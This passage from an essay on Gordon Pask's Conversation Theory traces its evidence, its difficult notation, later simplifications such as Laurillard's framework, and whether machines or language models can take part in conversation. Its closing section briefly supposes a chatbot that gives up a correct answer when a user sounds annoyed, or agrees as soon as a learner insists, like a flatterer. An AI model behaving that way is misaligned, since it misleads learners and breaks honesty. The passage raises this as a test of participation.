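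Later research has not found benefits nearly this large. In 2004 the education researcher Frank Coffield and colleagues reviewed the main theories of learning style and found the evidence for matching contradictory and too weak to guide teaching. In 2024 Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger combined the results of 21 studies and found an average benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations. Only about a quarter of the outcomes showed the pattern needed to support matching, in which at least two types of learner each do better with material suited to their style. They concluded that the benefit was too small and too infrequent to justify widespread use.

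Those 21 studies dealt with preferences for seeing or hearing information, so they do not directly test Pask's distinction between serialists and holists. But his figures look extraordinary beside theirs. Among the operation learners who studied Gandlemullers, the gap between matched and mismatched programmes was about nine standard deviations, roughly thirty times the average in the 2024 analysis. An effect that large should be easy to reproduce with a few dozen students, provided that people outside the original group classify the students and write the material.

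## Obscure writing and the question of machine participants, 1976 to 2026

Anyone outside Pask's group who wanted to repeat these experiments first had to get through his books, which even his admirers found hard. Ranulph Glanville called the three books of 1975 and 1976 long and difficult in *An Approach to Cybernetics (Gordon Pask, 1961)*, an essay on Pask's first book. Glanville had been Pask's student while Pask was developing the theory, and he admitted that this made it easier for him to approach than it is for most readers.

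Glanville attributed the difficulty partly to the subject and partly to a habit that Pask called adumbration. Pask brought in as many things as he could to support an argument, and sometimes they obscured it. The formal statements and very complex diagrams added to the difficulty. Glanville also listed a more serious fault among the usual criticisms of Pask, that he made claims without enough justification.

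### Ordinary words and private symbols

Pask gave everyday words technical meanings and then adjusted those meanings. A teacher who reads that a pupil "has a concept" will probably think of a definition the pupil can recite, but Pask meant a procedure. In passages from 1975 that Manning quotes, a concept is also "some sort of process", and an organisation that forms and tests a hypothesis. By 1976 it is a compiled program. These descriptions are compatible, but readers have to work that out. Pask also changed some labels. The behaviour graph of the 1976 book serves much the same purpose as the earlier "task structure", which covers all the ways a learner may model a topic.

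In the preface to *Conversation Theory*, Pask said that he had kept technical jargon to a minimum. The same preface contains the phrase "local synchronicity (of a priori asynchronous systems)". Systems are asynchronous when each runs at its own pace, and locally synchronous when they run in step for a while, as when two people who were thinking separately work through a topic together.

The symbols vary in how much they help. Pask adapted one formula from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's logic of commands:

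⟨Z! X | Y⟩

Z is the person addressed, X is what that person should do, and Y is the circumstance. If X is "explain how to get water" and Y is "I am thirsty", the formula is a thirsty person's request for directions to the tap. English does this just as well. The definition of memory gains more from notation:

Memory(R) = Rep¹[Rep⁰(R)]

Here R is a topic, Rep⁰ is the learner's concept, which reproduces the topic, and Rep¹ reproduces the concept. The formula shows that remembering is the same kind of operation as having a concept, one level up.

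Pask knew that his idiom made his work harder to understand. He wrote in the 1976 preface that other people had often had the same thoughts, but that differences in idiom and method hid the similarities. After talking with the American artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky, he decided that Minsky's theory of "frames" was more or less the same as his own theory of concepts. Few readers could have guessed this from the two vocabularies. He also rewrote substantial parts of the book after seminars with two visiting logicians, Gergely and Németi, because he preferred a simplified form of their mathematics to a home-made "string and sealing wax" calculus. This probably explains some of the changes in notation that trouble people who read the books in order.

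Pask's first book, *An Approach to Cybernetics*, shows that he could write more clearly. It is only 128 pages long, and Glanville praised its clarity, although he still had to read it in short stretches because it is so compressed. When people remarked on the clarity, Stafford Beer told them to look at the acknowledgements, where Pask thanked Heinz von Foerster. Glanville heard this from Beer's widow, Allenna Leonard, and concluded that von Foerster had been a stern editor. If so, some of the obscurity of the later books came from a lack of editing rather than from the ideas.

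### Simpler versions of the theory

Glanville thought Conversation Theory "dreadfully undervalued", and complained that self-described experts kept reinventing it badly without having heard of Pask. In another essay, *And he was magic* (2001), he reduced Pask's contribution to one idea, that cybernetics is about interaction, not action and reaction. A trainee who presses a key when a lamp lights is reacting, whereas a musician playing with Musicolour, Pask's light-show machine, was interacting with it because each changed what the other did next.

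That idea is simple, but it leaves out the requirements that make the theory testable, which are that a learner must build a working model and derive the topic from other topics. Glanville's defence also did not fully extend to Interaction of Actors Theory, the successor Pask worked on in his last years. In *Conversation and Design*, Glanville wrote that it was "not at all clear" what Pask was getting at or how literally he meant it. Glanville believed the work was still incomplete when Pask died.

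Paul Pangaro, another of Pask's collaborators, told readers how much effort each work would take. His online archive describes a group of Pask's review papers as "relatively accessible", and a 2018 repost titled *gordon pask pdfs other resources from the pangaro archive* lists the three books under "Maximum Investment". Pangaro also explained the two levels of Pask's conversational language with an everyday example. "I can get a glass of water" belongs to the lower level, and "I am thirsty" belongs to the upper level because it gives the reason for getting the water.

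Manning blamed the theory's neglect on its "general inaccessibility and growing obscureness", and tried to restate it in terms philosophers already use, those of inferential semantics. This is the view that a word's meaning lies in the inferences it allows. Someone who knows what "west" means can infer that if one city lies west of another, the second lies east of the first. Having the concept "west" therefore requires having "east", so nobody can have just one concept. The American philosopher Robert Brandom developed this view in a major 1994 book. Manning points out that two years earlier Pask and Gerard de Zeeuw had written that no concept can exist on its own.

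The comparison makes the entailment mesh much easier to grasp, because each link in the mesh is an inference the learner is entitled to make. It fits the other half of the theory less well, because Brandom's speakers give and ask for reasons, while Pask's learners must also make something that works. A person could correctly infer "stores charge" from "capacitor" without being able to build the circuit. Manning keeps the practical side in his account but argues that Pask's group paid too little attention to norms, the social rules that determine which moves are correct and that are central for Brandom.

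Diana Laurillard, a British education researcher, built a simpler model for teachers, the Conversational Framework. Davis and Francis (2021), in *Laurillard Conversational Framework*, date it to the 1990s and describe four parts: the teacher's concepts, the learning environment the teacher constructs, the student's concepts and the student's actions. Discussion, adaptation, interaction and reflection connect them. Laurillard (2009), in *The pedagogical challenges to collaborative technologies*, added the learner's fellow students to the model.

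Laurillard kept Pask's two levels, one where people discuss ideas and one where they act on a task, and the links between them. Learners repeatedly use their ideas to adjust what they do, and use the results to revise their ideas. The task should also provide what she calls intrinsic feedback, where the result itself shows how close the learner came. A child filling a bucket from a beaker gets this kind of feedback, unlike a pupil who gets back a page of ticks and crosses.

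Unlike Pask, she did not aim to explain learning, and wrote that her framework is "not an explanatory theory". It has no entailment mesh, no P-individuals and no fixed test of understanding. Learners produce something, such as a lab report or a sculpture, and the teacher judges how well they have understood. The exchange is openly unequal. The teacher defines the concept and designs the practice, and learns more from the students about teaching than about the subject.

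The simplification made the theory useful for planning a lesson. A podcast, for example, serves the same purpose as a lecture, since both present the teacher's idea without letting the learner try anything. A supervised workshop in which pairs make something together covers the whole framework. Laurillard also found a way to include subjects that have no equivalent of an electricity bench. In one exercise she analysed, students who disagree on a questionnaire work in pairs, write out arguments for their answers, and get feedback by comparing their arguments. This extends the theory but weakens Pask's test, because a bad argument can survive a friendly discussion, whereas a badly wired circuit will not run. Laurillard acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated such exercises for the effects her framework predicts.

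### Conversing through machines

Laurillard's technologies are tools that teachers and learners use. Pask wrote things that seem to conflict about whether a machine could itself take part in a conversation. In 1961 he counted "men, animals or machines" as observers if they could learn about their surroundings. In *Conversation Theory* he let a mechanised system such as CASTE, his computer-run tutorial, replace the human interviewer "for many purposes". But in a paper from the same year he said that the learner does not converse with the computer.

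The two statements of 1976 are consistent because CASTE was an agent that acted for the experimenter and applied an expert's standards. A participant, in Pask's strict sense, is a system of concepts that maintains itself, and CASTE's program had no concepts of electricity to maintain. The learner's real partner was either the absent expert or a second point of view in the learner's own head.

Pask generalized the argument in "The Limits of Togetherness" (1980), a keynote address to the world congress of the International Federation for Information Processing. He distinguished communication, the passing and transforming of signals, from conversation, the sharing of concepts. Conversation needs some communication, but a great deal of communication can take place without it. For example, someone who books a train ticket online exchanges many signals with the railway's computer without sharing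 any concepts with it.

Pask held that people converse through machines rather than with them, because nobody can disagree with a machine. His definition of agreement requires each participant to have a procedure of his or her own for the topic. Two people who compare their procedures may find that they differ, and then either may have to change. CASTE often rejected learners' models, but it could only report that a model fell outside what the expert had allowed. It had no procedure of its own to defend or give up, so a learner who thought the map was wrong was disagreeing with the expert, just as a reader who objects to a textbook disagrees with its author.

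Pask allowed an exception for populations of interacting machines. The clumsy phrase about synchronicity suggests that this was because a conversation needs systems that start out independent and then become synchronized. An ordinary computer of the time carried out instructions one at a time under a single clock. Several machines that ran separately and affected one another could in principle have separate points of view, and so might or might not come to agree. His objection was therefore to a certain kind of machine and did not depend on what it was made of, since an M-individual could be either a body or a machine.

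He also warned about communication that only looks like conversation. As networks spread, people could exchange more and more messages and mistake the volume for shared understanding. The danger is greatest when the exchange looks most like a conversation, with questions, answers and polite turns, because the participants then have less reason to check whether they understand each other.

### Language models as participants

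A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, and it can keep up an exchange on almost any subject. Sharples (2023), in *Towards social generative AI for education*, was among the first to apply Pask to such systems. He drew on Pask's image of "minds in motion" inhabiting a medium of computers and networks. Pask used "mind" for any system of language that produces thought, feeling or behaviour once something sets it going. Even a play script could qualify, and Sharples included language models too. He credited Pask with foreseeing artificial intelligences as participants in educational dialogue. That claim fits Pask's broad definition of a mind, but it is hard to reconcile with the 1980 address unless the exception for populations of machines applies.

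Sharples gives an example of students arguing with ChatGPT about whether conflict can be fruitful. ChatGPT answered that conflict needs careful handling and a constructive culture. A student then asked whether this meant that only an elite could benefit. ChatGPT replied, "Not at all," and explained that anyone can learn the skills involved. It rejected an inference that its designers had never listed in advance and gave a reason for doing so, which CASTE could not have done.

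Sharples did not think this was enough for full participation. He wanted systems that set explicit goals, learn from their mistakes, support their opinions with evidence a person can check, and explain the "what", "how" and "why" of a conversation. He thought a learner needs a long-term memory and the ability to consolidate what it gains from each exchange, and that the chatbots of 2023 had neither. Developers have since given many chatbots a memory that carries over between sessions. But a file of notes about earlier chats is not a memory in Pask's sense, because that kind of memory has to rebuild a way of doing something. A system that used its notes to reconstruct an explanation would come closer.

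Other writers have used the theory as a design guide. In *Conversation Theory for Design Agents* (2023), Steve Battle proposed using it to build language-model agents that develop a shared map of a subject through dialogue. In 2025, Manning wrote about designing agents that form and share concepts. In another paper that year, *A Concept Must Be Some Kind of Process*, he described a concept as a process that keeps a set of relations coherent when something incompatible turns up. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), a position paper, uses Conversation Theory as a model of how people and AI agents might build knowledge together by refining, splitting and merging ideas. That account is so broad that it fits almost any productive meeting. Battle's proposal keeps more of Pask's theory, since a shared map gives the partners something definite to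 agree or disagree about.

Salvaggio (2024), writing for the Slovenian digital arts organisation Ljudmila, drew on Pask to treat a language model as a web of social and technical decisions instead of a sealed box. This suggests a way to keep the 1980 view, since a person who argues with a chatbot would be conversing through it with the people who wrote its training text and those who shaped its answers. However, the chatbot's answers may express a position that none of these people ever held, whereas a learner using CASTE could in principle have consulted the expert directly.

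The case for counting a chatbot as a participant is fairly strong on Pask's own terms. It can explain a topic, derive it from others, and play either part in teachback. Asked about the spring and the electrical circuit, it can write a working simulation of each. Pask also did not set a very high bar for a P-individual. His examples in 1975 included a role in society and a character in a play, which any competent actor can perform. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026), working from other sources, the philosophers Gilbert Simondon and Charles Peirce, similarly concludes that talking with an artificial agent is genuine conversation. It treats conversation as address, response, uptake, contestation and changes of meaning. Contestation is close to what Pask thought machines could not offer. But he also required a procedure that works, and two parties can contest a point at length without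 either having one.

The case against counting a chatbot as a participant is that its objections may not come from any stable point of view. If it defends a claim in one conversation and the opposite claim in the next, or drops a correct answer because the user sounds annoyed, then it has no lasting set of concepts distinct from the user's. Its agreement would then be worth little, like a flatterer's. Pask's exception for populations does not obviously help, because several chatbots arguing among themselves may lack the independence it requires if they are copies of one model.

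Almotahari (2025) objects on moral grounds in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. Almotahari argues that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for each other, a form of respect that calls for respect in return. Almotahari holds that people owe language models no such respect, and infers that the models are not cooperative conversation partners. Pask's definitions do not settle this question. Two rivals who dislike each other can reach an understanding, in Pask's sense, if their models run and their derivations hold.

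An experiment could reveal more about Pask's question than definitions can. A learner might wrongly insist to a chatbot that a pendulum follows the rule for simple harmonic motion however wide its swing. To count as a participant, the chatbot should disagree, explain why, and build a simulation that shows the rule failing as the swing grows. It should also concede when the learner is right about something else, and take the same positions for the same reasons in a new conversation a month later. If a chatbot did all this reliably, Pask's reason for saying that people cannot converse with machines would no longer apply to it. If it agreed as soon as the learner insisted, the exchange would be the kind of communication he warned about.
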